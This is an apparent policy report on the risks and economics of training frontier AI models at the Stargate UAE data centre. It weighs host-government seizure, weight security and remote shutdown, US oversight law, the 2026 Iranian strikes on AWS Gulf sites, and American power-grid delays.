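The economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 how a host government gains power over a foreign company once the company has built something it cannot move. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) reviews the theory. Before investing, the company can choose among several countries, so the host offers good terms. Once the plant is built, the company cannot leave without losing it. The government sees the profits, local firms learn the business, and the original terms start to look too generous. The government may then raise taxes, add conditions or, in the extreme case, take the plant.

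The theory fitted the mines and oil fields that developing countries nationalised in the 1970s, but it fitted factories much less well. A study of foreign companies in India between 1973 and 1985 found that those with more advanced technology were better at keeping their original terms. In Mexico, the government's bargaining position was strongest when foreign carmakers arrived and weakened as they became part of the local economy. In both countries, the companies had newer technology that the host still wanted.

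A data centre is as hard to move as a mine, but it loses its value far sooner. On the five-year depreciation schedule, a $30 billion data centre is worth $12 billion after three years, and the host then needs American suppliers to replace the chips. Over several years, the falling value and the need for new chips both work in the developer's favour.

The host's leverage grows during a training run. A halt in the first week does little except delay the developer, but a late checkpoint contains months of work, and by then the developer may have promised customers a release date. The developer should therefore avoid leases and power contracts that come up for renewal near the end of a run.

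Eden and colleagues treat Vernon's theory as a special case of repeated bargaining over many policies. In Abu Dhabi, the government might raise the price of electricity or demand that the developer reserve some capacity for Emirati users. Such pressure is much more likely than a military seizure, and harder for Washington to punish.

### What the UAE would lose

In *From Crude to Compute*, Soliman (2025) describes the Gulf states and the United States as dependent on each other. The Gulf states need American chips and technical talent, while the United States needs Gulf energy and capital. He recommends a formal agreement between them. China cannot yet export enough advanced chips for a gigawatt site, though Soliman thinks it may be able to in a few years.

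The host government would lose more than it gained by seizing a gigawatt site. It would get fewer chips than its reported quota of 500,000 a year, and it would probably lose all later deliveries. It would also put its American air defences at risk, soon after a war in which it needed them.

Washington could also retaliate by freezing Emirati investments in the United States, including the matching data centres. Allies can also help a company whose assets are seized. When Chile nationalised two American copper-mining companies in 1971, Kennecott got nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside the country. Anaconda had no allies in Chile and got nothing, according to a study that Eden and colleagues cite. OpenAI and Anthropic have a possible ally in their investor MGX, but its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so it could hardly oppose the Emirati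 government on its own.

These deterrents would weaken if a future US administration stopped chip deliveries, and the installed cluster would then be one of the UAE's few sources of leverage. The developer would be most exposed in a dispute that its own government had started.

### What a seized cluster is worth without the keys

A government that seized the site could not read the stored weights without the operator's decryption keys. Lacking the operator's passwords would be less of an obstacle, because engineers with physical access to the machines can usually reset the controls, wipe the drives and install new software. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch, so they would probably work for the government.

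On the five-year depreciation schedule, a $30 billion plant seized after two years would still be worth $18 billion. It would be worth less to the host government, which would have trouble getting spare parts and software updates and would have to find people able to run the cluster. The government could strip some racks for parts. No government has seized a frontier cluster, so any estimate of the lost value is a guess.

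The UAE could use the chips without the developer's model. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* reports that an Abu Dhabi university has built a reasoning model, K2 Think, from Alibaba's open Qwen model with help from G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras. A seized one-gigawatt cluster could run such models for years, but it would become less useful for frontier training much sooner because the largest clusters are growing so fast.

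A running cluster holds a decrypted copy of the weights in memory. Skilled engineers might be able to extract that copy if they kept the machines running and took their time, but it disappears if soldiers cut the power. The weights are therefore safest if the developer stops the machines before anyone reaches the cluster.

### The fear that a government would use the models itself

AI safety researchers worry about what an unaccountable government could do with both the chips and the model. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei compared advanced AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He feared that governments could use it to spy on whole populations, spread tailored propaganda, control swarms of armed drones and plan strategy. Repression has so far depended on people willing to carry out orders, and he argued that AI could remove this limit.

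Amodei wrote that the governments of non-democratic countries with large data centres "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" and use the AI inside them. He ranked these countries as the third-greatest danger, behind China's Communist Party and democracies that are competitive in AI, but ahead of AI companies. He considered expropriation a lesser risk because these countries have no companies that produce frontier models, so they could run advanced AI at large scale but not advance the frontier.

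In a footnote, Amodei gives the counterargument that large data centres in such countries could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them. He sees little risk unless the sites are very large, and on balance he advises caution about putting very large ones where the rule of law is weaker.

His reason for ranking these countries third is less convincing for a training site. Such a site holds the newest model, perhaps still without safeguards, and enough chips to run it for a whole government. The host still could not develop the next model, so its advantage would shrink as others moved ahead. But a year might be long enough for the host to do great harm to dissidents or a neighbouring country.

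Amodei is not neutral, since he runs a competitor of OpenAI, the developer behind Stargate UAE. But his company also has an Emirati investor, MGX, and the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Its weakest point is that the UAE can legally buy chips and run open models on them, so it doesn't need to seize anything to build a surveillance system. Seizure could add only the advantage of the newest private model over the best open one. The larger that advantage, the stronger the case for keeping the training run out of the country.

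### Whether Washington could inspect or stop the run

No federal law requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run, at home or abroad. BIS can stop further chip shipments, and its June 2026 action against Anthropic suggests that it can restrict who may use a model. Neither power allows it to order installed chips switched off.

The president might be able to stop a training run at a site leased from an Emirati company. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him block dealings in foreign-owned property after he declares a national emergency, and such a site involves foreign-owned property. The developer could challenge the order in court but would probably have to stop the run until the court ruled.

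Inspection is harder abroad. BIS can demand records from an American company, but its officer in the UAE needs the Emirati government's cooperation to visit a building.

The White House accord of September 2026 does not fill the gap. President Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies agreed on independent audits and other safety controls, and Trump planned a ten-person oversight board, but the standards are voluntary (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one term as "police yourselves".

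In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would give the government real powers. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Stanton (2026) quotes the main proposals in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. They apply to companies and their models, so they could cover a run in Abu Dhabi if Congress wrote the law that way:

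- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model. They could do this from California.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. The developer would have to bring a copy home or let the testers connect to the site.
- Outside evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety work. They could do most of it at headquarters, but would need Emirati visas to check the site.
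- The government could block training that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. It would send the order to the American company, which would have to stop its machines wherever they were.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve future models until a waiting period had passed. Regulators would have to know what every large cluster was doing, including those abroad.

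This kind of order would not apply to an Emirati company that trained its own model on its own chips. Washington would have to threaten G42's chip supply instead.

The proposals are unlikely to become law soon. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation. A training run that starts in Abu Dhabi in 2027 would therefore probably face no such rules, though one that starts in 2029 might.

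### Whether the developer could stop it from California

A developer that owns and operates its machines can stop a run remotely by cancelling the job in the software that assigns work to the chips. It can then withdraw the decryption keys so that nobody on site can restart the model from the stored files. If G42 operated the machines, the developer would have to rely on G42's software, and perhaps its staff, to stop the run.

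A remote shutdown command can't arrive if someone has cut the cable. The developer could instead make the machines request a new key from California at regular intervals and shut down if no reply comes. With a one-hour interval, a host government that isolated the site would have at most an hour to attack the running machines. But any outage that lasted an hour would also stop the run, so anyone able to cut the connection could stop it. A three-day interval would let the run continue through most outages, but it would also give an attacker up to three days to attack the running machines.

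A developer worried mainly about seizure should choose the short interval and accept some lost work. It should also store no permanent keys in the UAE. These precautions could still fail against someone who had tampered with the hardware, because the shutdown depends on machines in the host's territory working as programmed.

Washington would depend on the same system. If it ordered a halt, the developer would have to pass the command on, and the Emirati authorities might object to losing the business or the prestige. They could not easily keep the model running without the developer's keys, but they could refuse to let inspectors in to confirm that it had stopped. Power readings would help, because an idle cluster draws much less electricity than one in training, but those readings would come from the local utility.

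### The Gulf's complaint about American control

Gulf governments see too much foreign control in the same arrangements that worry Washington. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes how the UAE pays for "sovereign" AI infrastructure but needs continuing American approval for the chips inside it. An American halt order would go further by letting officials in Washington shut down a cluster built with Emirati money and run on Emirati power.

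Keeping data in the host country doesn't free it from American law, because the US CLOUD Act lets American courts order an American company to hand over data it holds abroad. If a ministry used an American AI service to plan for a crisis, its questions would reveal which crises it feared. A national oil company's questions could reveal its production forecasts and trading strategy.

This complaint is much stronger when the site serves models to users than when it trains a frontier model. An American developer training in Abu Dhabi need not handle any Emirati government data, so American access to the site would reveal few Emirati secrets. The UAE's objection to a halt order would be mostly about money and status.

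The Gulf states have responded by diversifying their technology partners. MGX has invested in the French developer Mistral as well as in American companies, and Saudi Arabia has kept Huawei equipment in its mobile network. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia weaken their position with American suppliers by competing with each other instead of bargaining together as they sometimes have over oil.

The danger for the developer is that the UAE tries to recover some control by asking for a share of the capacity, a say over halts or a copy of the keys. The developer could reasonably agree to reserve chips for Emirati users in a separate building. It should refuse to share the keys, and the lease should state that a halt ordered by the US government is not a breach. Otherwise the landlord could claim damages, or the right to take back the building, because the developer obeyed American law.

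## Whether the site could survive an attack: the Iran war

Brookings points out that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a site's physical safety. On 1 March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Reuters called it the first known case of military action disrupting a data centre run by a major American technology company, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

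### The March strikes

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centres or groups of them. If a fire or power cut stops one zone, customers can carry on in another. AWS had three zones in the UAE and three sites in Bahrain.

At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time, objects struck one of the Emirati data centres and started a fire. Firefighters then cut off the mains supply and the generators, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. The next morning AWS reported a "localized power issue" in Bahrain and soon estimated that repairs would take at least a day. In the early hours of 3 March, local time, it explained that drones had hit two buildings in the UAE directly and that another had landed close enough to a building in Bahrain to damage it. The notices, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026),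 list structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting.

Two of the three Emirati zones failed together. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard recovery plans assume only one zone will fail at a time. So customers who had spread their systems across zones still lost service. There was little disruption outside the region.

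### How a one-day repair became a permanent loss

*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone failed in April and took AWS's whole Bahrain region offline. At the end of that month, AWS told customers to expect several more months of disruption.

On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had kept running in March. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

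Iran attacked Bahrain again in July, after President Trump had declared a ceasefire "over". The Revolutionary Guards said several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure there, a claim CNBC could not verify (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). Just Security reports the hits as fact. Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline since April, but the July missiles may have ended any chance of repairing it.

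### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran has also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus by name. In April its armed forces released a video that identified Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the site, whose location had not been public. The caption read, "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war (The Straits Times).

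Iranian state media said the Guards had chosen Amazon's Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. A developer could keep such work out of its cluster, but that might not help much. The Guards also threatened Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Google in April, and Nvidia is a partner in Stargate UAE.

The war has not ended. An interim deal in June failed to hold, and Iran later ruled out talks with Washington until seven conditions were met, according to *Middle East conflict* (Hilotin, Borbon and colleagues, 2026). The UAE shot down an Iranian drone over its waters at the end of August. Bahrain intercepted several Iranian attacks on 14 November (Emirates 24|7, *Bahrain intercepts and destroys several Iranian aerial attacks*, 2026).

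On 4 December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and Saudi Arabia had intercepted a missile aimed at Riyadh for the second night running. *Live updates* reports that Trump said renewed Israeli strikes on Iran would "certainly make sense", and that he had put off a decision on new strikes until the new year. Israel's prime minister has reportedly proposed a campaign that could include Iran's energy infrastructure. If that infrastructure is attacked, Iran might retaliate against power plants in the Gulf, and a data centre could lose its electricity without being hit.

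### Which parts fail first

An attacker can disable a data centre without reaching the chips, its most expensive part. According to Brookings, losing cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Much of this equipment stands outdoors, where it is easy to find and hard to shield.

Operators would have the least time to respond to a cooling failure. A Blackwell rack turns almost all of its 100 kilowatts into heat. If the coolant stopped flowing while the chips kept working, a 1.4-tonne rack would warm by roughly 9°C a minute, and the chips much faster. They would shut down automatically, which would protect the hardware but stop the training run. Large power transformers are the slowest part to replace, since manufacturers often take two years or more to deliver one.

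The Amazon strikes fit this pattern. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that one site lost 14 racks of servers, that others were damaged, and that the fire-suppression system caused flooding. A gigawatt site would hold thousands of racks, so losing 14 would barely reduce its capacity. Replacing them at $3 million each would cost $42 million. If the whole site stood idle, it would lose that much value in less than three days, and about $3.2 billion over 198 days. Amazon's outage lasted at least that long.

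### Why a training run is affected differently

A training run can restart from its last checkpoint, so a strike that cut the power for two days would delay it by little more than two days. By contrast, an outage at a cloud service is an emergency from the first minute because shops, banks and government offices depend on the service.

That is only true if the checkpoint survives, and Amazon's customers lost data they had kept in one place. A developer therefore needs copies outside the Gulf. Under a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, a full checkpoint of perhaps 28 terabytes would take 280 days to transfer, so the developer would have to fly copies out on encrypted drives. Weekly flights would limit the loss to about a week of training, as long as the airport stayed open.

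A long outage is much worse for a training run than for most cloud customers. AWS told its customers to move to other regions, and Amazon reported that many were soon running their applications from elsewhere. A company that needs a few hundred servers can usually find them, but a developer that lost a cluster of 2 million H100-equivalents would need one of the largest sites in the world, and the few that exist are normally busy.

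The developer could continue on a smaller cluster at home. With a quarter of the computing power, the last 60 days of a run would take 240 days. The developer could also wait for repairs, but over 198 days the computing power used for frontier training would grow about 2.4 times, and the finished model might no longer be at the frontier.

### Protecting the campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Besides spreading the later phases over several sites, they are considering the measures below, according to Reuters' sources.

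| Measure | What it could protect | What would remain exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Underground halls | Chips and stored checkpoints | Chillers, transformers and power lines on the surface |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Halls, against fragments and near misses | Outdoor equipment |
| Drone and missile interceptors | The whole site, while stocks last | Anything that gets through a large attack |
| Electronic jamming | The whole site, against drones that need a radio or satellite signal | Drones that steer without one |
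| Backup power and cooling | The run, if one system fails | Both systems, if they stand close together |

Underground construction offers only partial protection, because a gigawatt of computing produces a gigawatt of heat, which the operator has to release above ground. An attacker who destroyed the chillers would stop the cluster even if every chip survived. The cluster could restart once new chillers arrived, whereas a burnt-out hall would also need new chips.

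Officials are also considering placing some facilities inside mountains, but these would be for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The UAE's mountains are in the north and east. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE are already standing, so the developer could protect them with concrete, jamming and interceptors but could not put the halls underground.

Air defence can stop most drones and still fail to protect a cluster. If it stops 95% of incoming drones and Iran sends 60, three get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Brookings doubts that hardening and air defence can reliably stop sustained attacks by cheap drones or protect the surrounding power supply.

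Nobody has published the cost of these changes, and Reuters could not determine how they would affect the budget. Still, some hardening is probably worth paying for. For example, a $30 billion site might contain $24 billion of computing equipment, which would be worth $12 billion on average over five years. If hardening added $600 million to the cost of the site, it would pay for itself by cutting the chance of losing all of that equipment over those years by five percentage points. That seems easy to achieve at a site that Iran has threatened by name. The war has also raised ordinary building costs and slowed construction.

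G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. Both statements could be true even if the site is being redesigned, since the first gigawatt could go ahead while planners moved the rest. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan. A developer should ask G42 for the plan to protect the developer's own building, including the chillers and the substation.

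### Splitting one run between several sites

Dispersal makes it harder to destroy all of the UAE's computing power at once. But it does little to protect the first gigawatt of capacity, which will apparently stay near Al Dhafra and is the most likely place for a frontier training run. A developer that wanted more than a gigawatt would have to train one model across several sites.

The usual method gives each site a full copy of the model and a different batch of data. After every step, the sites exchange their corrections, average them and apply the result, so all the copies stay identical. With two sites and a model of 2 trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each site would send the other 4 terabytes per step. If a step took ten seconds, the link would have to carry 3.2 terabits a second.

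That is expensive but possible, since a modern pair of optical fibres can carry several times as much. Distance within the UAE is not a problem either, because a signal travels 300 km in 1.5 milliseconds. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centres in this way.

Researchers have also found ways for sites to communicate less during training. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In tests on models of up to 400 million parameters, eight groups of machines matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. These results are encouraging, but a 2-trillion-parameter model would be 200 times larger than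 Prime Intellect's, and the method may not work as well for a frontier run.

With 500 times less data, the link in the example would need only 6.4 gigabits a second on average. That is still about 70 terabytes a day, roughly 700 times the 100-gigabyte limit that would slow down a thief. The draft standard for the highest level of security would forbid such links altogether. Every site would also hold a copy of the weights, so dispersal gives spies more buildings and cables to attack, even though it reduces the damage from a missile.

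Splitting a training run across several sites makes interruptions more likely but a complete halt less likely. Suppose five sites each have a 5% chance of being knocked out in a year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one fails is about 23%, compared with 5% for a single site. But if one fails, the other four could restart from a checkpoint and finish the remaining work in 25% more time. If the run used only one site, losing it would end the run there.

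That calculation is weak because it assumes the sites would fail independently. Iran disabled two of Amazon's three Emirati zones on the same day, and sites across the UAE would all be within range of the same missiles. They might also depend on the same grid and gas supply. Putting half of the run in Texas would protect it far better than putting half in Fujairah, but the developer would then need a very large site in Texas.

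### Who would defend the site

The UAE would have to defend the campus with its own forces and whatever help the United States chose to give. The framework the two governments published in May 2025 deals with investment and security standards and does not mention air defence. American troops at Al Dhafra may bring defences that also cover the campus, but the base also attracts attacks.

Before the war, some analysts thought the Gulf states were investing in American AI partly to secure American protection. Just Security observes that Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are instead dealing with the consequences of a war that Washington led. American computing power in the UAE did not deter Iran, and it may have been why Iran attacked Amazon's buildings.

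The number of interceptors is likely to limit the site's defence more than their cost. An Iranian attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot interceptor about $4 million. Shooting down 50 drones with one Patriot each would cost $200 million, far more than the drones cost but less than 1% of the price of the site. But a missile fired to protect a cluster is no longer available for an airport or a desalination plant. If stocks ran low, the Emirati government would have good reason to protect drinking water before an American company's training run.

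### Sabotage in the United States

American sites are also vulnerable to attack. In 2013 gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In 2021 a court sentenced a Texas man to ten years in prison for plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia. The FBI had infiltrated the plot. Distance from an enemy does not guarantee safety. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to strike Russian air bases, one of them more than 4,000 km from Ukraine's border. A saboteur could attack a data centre in Texas the same way, aiming for the same chillers and transformers.

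This is a good argument for protecting American sites better, but a site in Abu Dhabi would still be more exposed. A hostile state would have to smuggle people or weapons into the United States and could probably do so only a few times before the authorities reacted. Iran can fire at Abu Dhabi repeatedly from its own territory and has said that it might. A site in Norway would be more like one in Texas in this respect.

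Repairs would also be easier in Texas. After a single act of sabotage, crews could start work as soon as the police let them in, and the developer might borrow a transformer from another American site. In Bahrain, AWS lost a second zone while still dealing with the damage to the first, and from the start it had to weigh the speed of repairs against the safety of its staff.

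## What a developer gains by not waiting for power at home

A developer would accept the risks of a site in Abu Dhabi mainly to get a large supply of electricity sooner than it could in the United States. Lower costs might be another reason, but the difference is small in published estimates. The gain therefore depends on how long the developer would really have to wait at home.

### Queues, permits and moratoriums in the United States

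The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centres will use 9 to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5% today. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity in 2030, 52% more than the research firm expected seven months earlier.

New power plants and grid connections in the United States take years. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, report that in 2024 a typical new power project waited 30 months for approval to connect to the grid and another 35 months to start operating. Data centres also wait to connect. The average wait is one to three years nationally, about three years in California and up to seven in northern Virginia. S&P Global puts the wait at six years or more in key markets.

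Political opposition can add to the delay. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium. Some counties already have moratoriums, according to Brookings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the broadest proposals to fail but say opposition is growing quickly.

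RAND (2025) warned that moving abroad would appeal more to companies if they could not get reliable, affordable power at home. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, calls the US energy system "ill-equipped" to absorb the surge in power demand in the short term, though it has an interest in data centres coming to the Gulf.

These complaints are strongest when applied to particular regions. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* points out that some regions can run short of power lines and connections even when the country as a whole generates enough electricity. A developer can therefore avoid northern Virginia and look for a training site in Texas or Indiana.

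### How much power one American site can supply

Three American sites already have more than 800 megawatts for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes an earlier RAND estimate that training could demand up to 1 gigawatt in a single location by 2028 and 8 gigawatts by 2030. New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt more than a year ahead of that estimate.

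The five largest sites that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are all in the United States. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico should reach 1,750. Epoch AI says about a fifth of its estimates are wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. If the New Mexico figure were too high by that factor, the site would have 1,250 megawatts, which is more than the gigawatt planned for Stargate UAE. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to need Abu Dhabi for its largest site.

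Larger American sites may follow. *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race* (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues, 2025) identified the Rockport power plant in Indiana as the most feasible single site, with an estimated 4.2 gigawatts of firm capacity by 2030. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) found only moderate potential at most of the 22 American sites it assessed. Two sites in Texas and one in Kansas City ranked highest.

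RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that a package of policy reforms could also free 92 to 297 gigawatts nationwide by 2030, including 65 to 130 from faster and cheaper grid connections, but the overall range is too wide to plan a project around.

The original plan for Abu Dhabi offered 5 gigawatts on one campus, more than any of these American sites. Spreading the later phases across several sites would remove much of that advantage for a single training run.

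### On-site gas as a way round the queue

Many American developers now install gas turbines or engines next to the data centre and connect it to the grid later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site can start operating in 18 months this way, compared with 30 if it waits for a grid connection. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts at Abilene running in 13 months. Texas regulators had approved ten gas turbines for the site 11 days after receiving the application.

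On-site power costs more, but electricity is a small part of an AI data centre's costs. Doubling the price of electricity would cost a 100-megawatt American site $441 million over its life, less than the $543 million cost of opening a year late.

Gas is harder to rely on for a gigawatt site. Delivery times for large turbines have stretched to two to three years or longer, and the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, but contractors have little experience powering a gigawatt site with them. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* also identifies supply-chain weaknesses in electrical equipment for grid and on-site power. A developer that has not yet ordered turbines cannot count on having gas power within 18 months.

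### What the Gulf offers

Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve a data centre first. An American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. The Emirati approach could make outages more common if planners add data centres faster than they reinforce the grid.

Cheap energy is a weaker reason to build in the UAE than it seems. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compared the cost of building and running a 100-megawatt site there and in the United States, and found similar totals. The United States had cheaper energy, a more favourable climate and a larger data-centre industry, but constructing the building cost more there and permits caused delays. GovAI calls its estimates provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the UAE.

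Gulf money is useful, but a developer can take it without building in the Gulf. MGX is a partner in the $500 billion Stargate project in the United States, and CSIS notes that it also joined Microsoft and BlackRock in a fund that could invest $100 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises a case study of Anthropic, which suggests that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. That may change, because the largest cloud companies were on course to be spending more on capital projects by the end of 2026 than their operations brought in.

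### How a two-month lead becomes a four-month lag

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. It combines costs, taxes and revenue over 12 years with an estimate of the site's value after that. The total for an American site is about $10 billion. Before the war, the UAE ranked first, 3.5% ahead of the United States. A typical site took about 22 months to start operating in the UAE and 24 in the United States, where the figure is the average of the gas and grid estimates.

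Just Security published an analysis, partly by the same researchers, that applied the model to the war. The analysis assumed a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost. With these assumptions, the UAE's 22 months become 28, its two-month lead becomes a four-month lag, and its returns fall about 1.7% below American ones.

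*The Compute Coalition* also covers a longer war, with a 12-month delay and increases in construction and insurance costs that are twice as large. In that scenario, the lag is ten months and the UAE falls 7.8% behind the United States, dropping to sixth place below Finland, Canada and India.

Most of the damage comes from the delay. On the American figures, opening six months late costs about $350 million, two-thirds of the roughly $520 million by which the UAE's position worsens in the shorter war.

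The assumed insurance rate may be too low for the UAE. One estimate made after the fighting began put war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for every $100 million covered. If that was an annual price, it was ten times the rate assumed for the shorter war.

The assumed delay may be an overestimate for projects that were already under way. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts were close to completion in December 2026, about 18 months after construction began. A new project would probably be delayed longer. The Next Web reported that the head of Pure Data Center Group had paused investment decisions in the Middle East, and CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* questions how a company's board could now justify a ten-year commitment there.

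The 22-month figure is uncertain because it rests largely on Epoch AI's forecast for Stargate UAE rather than on finished projects. It also leaves out early planning and permits, where the Gulf may save the most time. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that this matters less than it seems, because specialist firms often obtain the permits and then sell the sites to large technology companies.

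The researchers want AI computing concentrated in democracies, and Phillips-Robins advised the Biden administration's Commerce Secretary. But their model ranked the UAE first before the war, so their preference does not seem to have determined the result.

### From 100 megawatts to a gigawatt

Costs should scale fairly well from 100 megawatts to a gigawatt, since most of the money goes on chips and other equipment bought in proportion to the site's size. Construction and connection times are harder to extrapolate. GovAI's comparison leaves out the time needed to connect especially large sites, and that time could be the strongest reason to go to the UAE.

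The UAE has little experience at this scale. Its 35 data centres together have 358 megawatts, according to EnterpriseAM, and the research arm of the bank Emirates NBD expects the total to reach about 950 megawatts by 2028. Stargate UAE alone should have a gigawatt by then, so the bank is either more pessimistic about the project or counting capacity differently.

American builders have shown that they can work quickly at this scale. Epoch AI's records show Colossus 2 with no computing capacity in February 2025 and 946 megawatts about 20 months later. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to take about 31 months to reach its full gigawatt. Musk's company, which built Colossus 2, is unusually fast, so another American developer might take longer.

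### Weighing months against the chance of a loss

A developer can compare the two locations with a simple rule. Going abroad makes financial sense if:

**months gained × value of a month + savings > added probability of loss × size of loss**

The American delay figures imply that starting a month sooner is worth $45 million to $59 million for 100 megawatts, or roughly $0.5 billion for a gigawatt. This is far less than a month's revenue because a delay postpones most of the income rather than eliminating it.

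The UAE's pre-war lead of 3.5% was worth about $3.5 billion per gigawatt. The two months account for $1 billion of that, and lower taxes and other savings account for the remaining $2.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, including $14 billion for things other than computing hardware. If the war makes those things 10% more expensive, the savings fall by $1.4 billion.

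To estimate the loss, suppose the developer loses the whole site to an attack or seizure at some point in its first five years. If the computing hardware loses its value over five years and everything else over 20, the site is worth about $27 billion on average during that time. A further year's delay while the developer finds another cluster adds $6 billion, for a total of $33 billion.

| Comparison | Months gained in the UAE | Value of the time | Savings | Highest added chance of loss worth accepting |
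|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average US site, before the war | 2 | $1.0 billion | $2.5 billion | 11% |
| Average US site, six-month war delay | −4 | −$2.0 billion | $1.1 billion | None |
| US site with on-site gas, six-month war delay | −10 | −$5.0 billion | $1.1 billion | None |
| US site that waits 30 months for the grid, six-month war delay | 2 | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion | 6% |
| US site that waits four years for the grid, six-month war delay | 20 | $10.0 billion | $1.1 billion | 34% |

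The result depends mainly on the number of months gained. Each month offsets 1.5 percentage points of added risk, and the cases in the table differ by as much as 30 months. The savings matter only when the two sites would open at about the same time. If GovAI is right that total costs are similar, the acceptable risk before the war falls from 11% to 3%.

A leading developer might value each month saved at much more than $0.5 billion, because it could lose customers to competitors if its model is late. A higher value would strengthen the case for leaving a four-year queue for power, but it would also make a slower site in the UAE even less attractive.

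Insurance prices give a rough idea of the risk. The price of $5 million per $100 million might suggest that a site has a 5% chance of being lost each year, or about 23% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because insurers charge more than the losses they expect and that price dates from the first weeks of the war. At 1% a year, the five-year risk would be about 5%, just within the limit for a developer that faced a 30-month wait at home.

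The table covers only the loss of the whole site, not the theft of model weights. If stolen weights cost the developer $10 billion in lost advantage, a five-percentage-point increase in the chance of theft would cancel out the benefit of gaining one month. The developer would not bear most of the harm if China obtained its best model, so a site could be worthwhile for the developer and still be a bad bargain for the United States.

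A long wait at home also doesn't make the Gulf the best alternative. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay puts the United States behind Finland, India and Canada as well as the UAE. A developer stuck in an American queue should therefore compare Abu Dhabi with Finland and Canada, where the risk of a missile attack is much lower.

### Would the Gulf states turn to China?

Supporters of Gulf sites argue that if American companies stay away, Chinese suppliers will take their place. Some already operate there. Alibaba's cloud business, for example, has opened a second data centre in Dubai, nine years after its first. China has also put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014.

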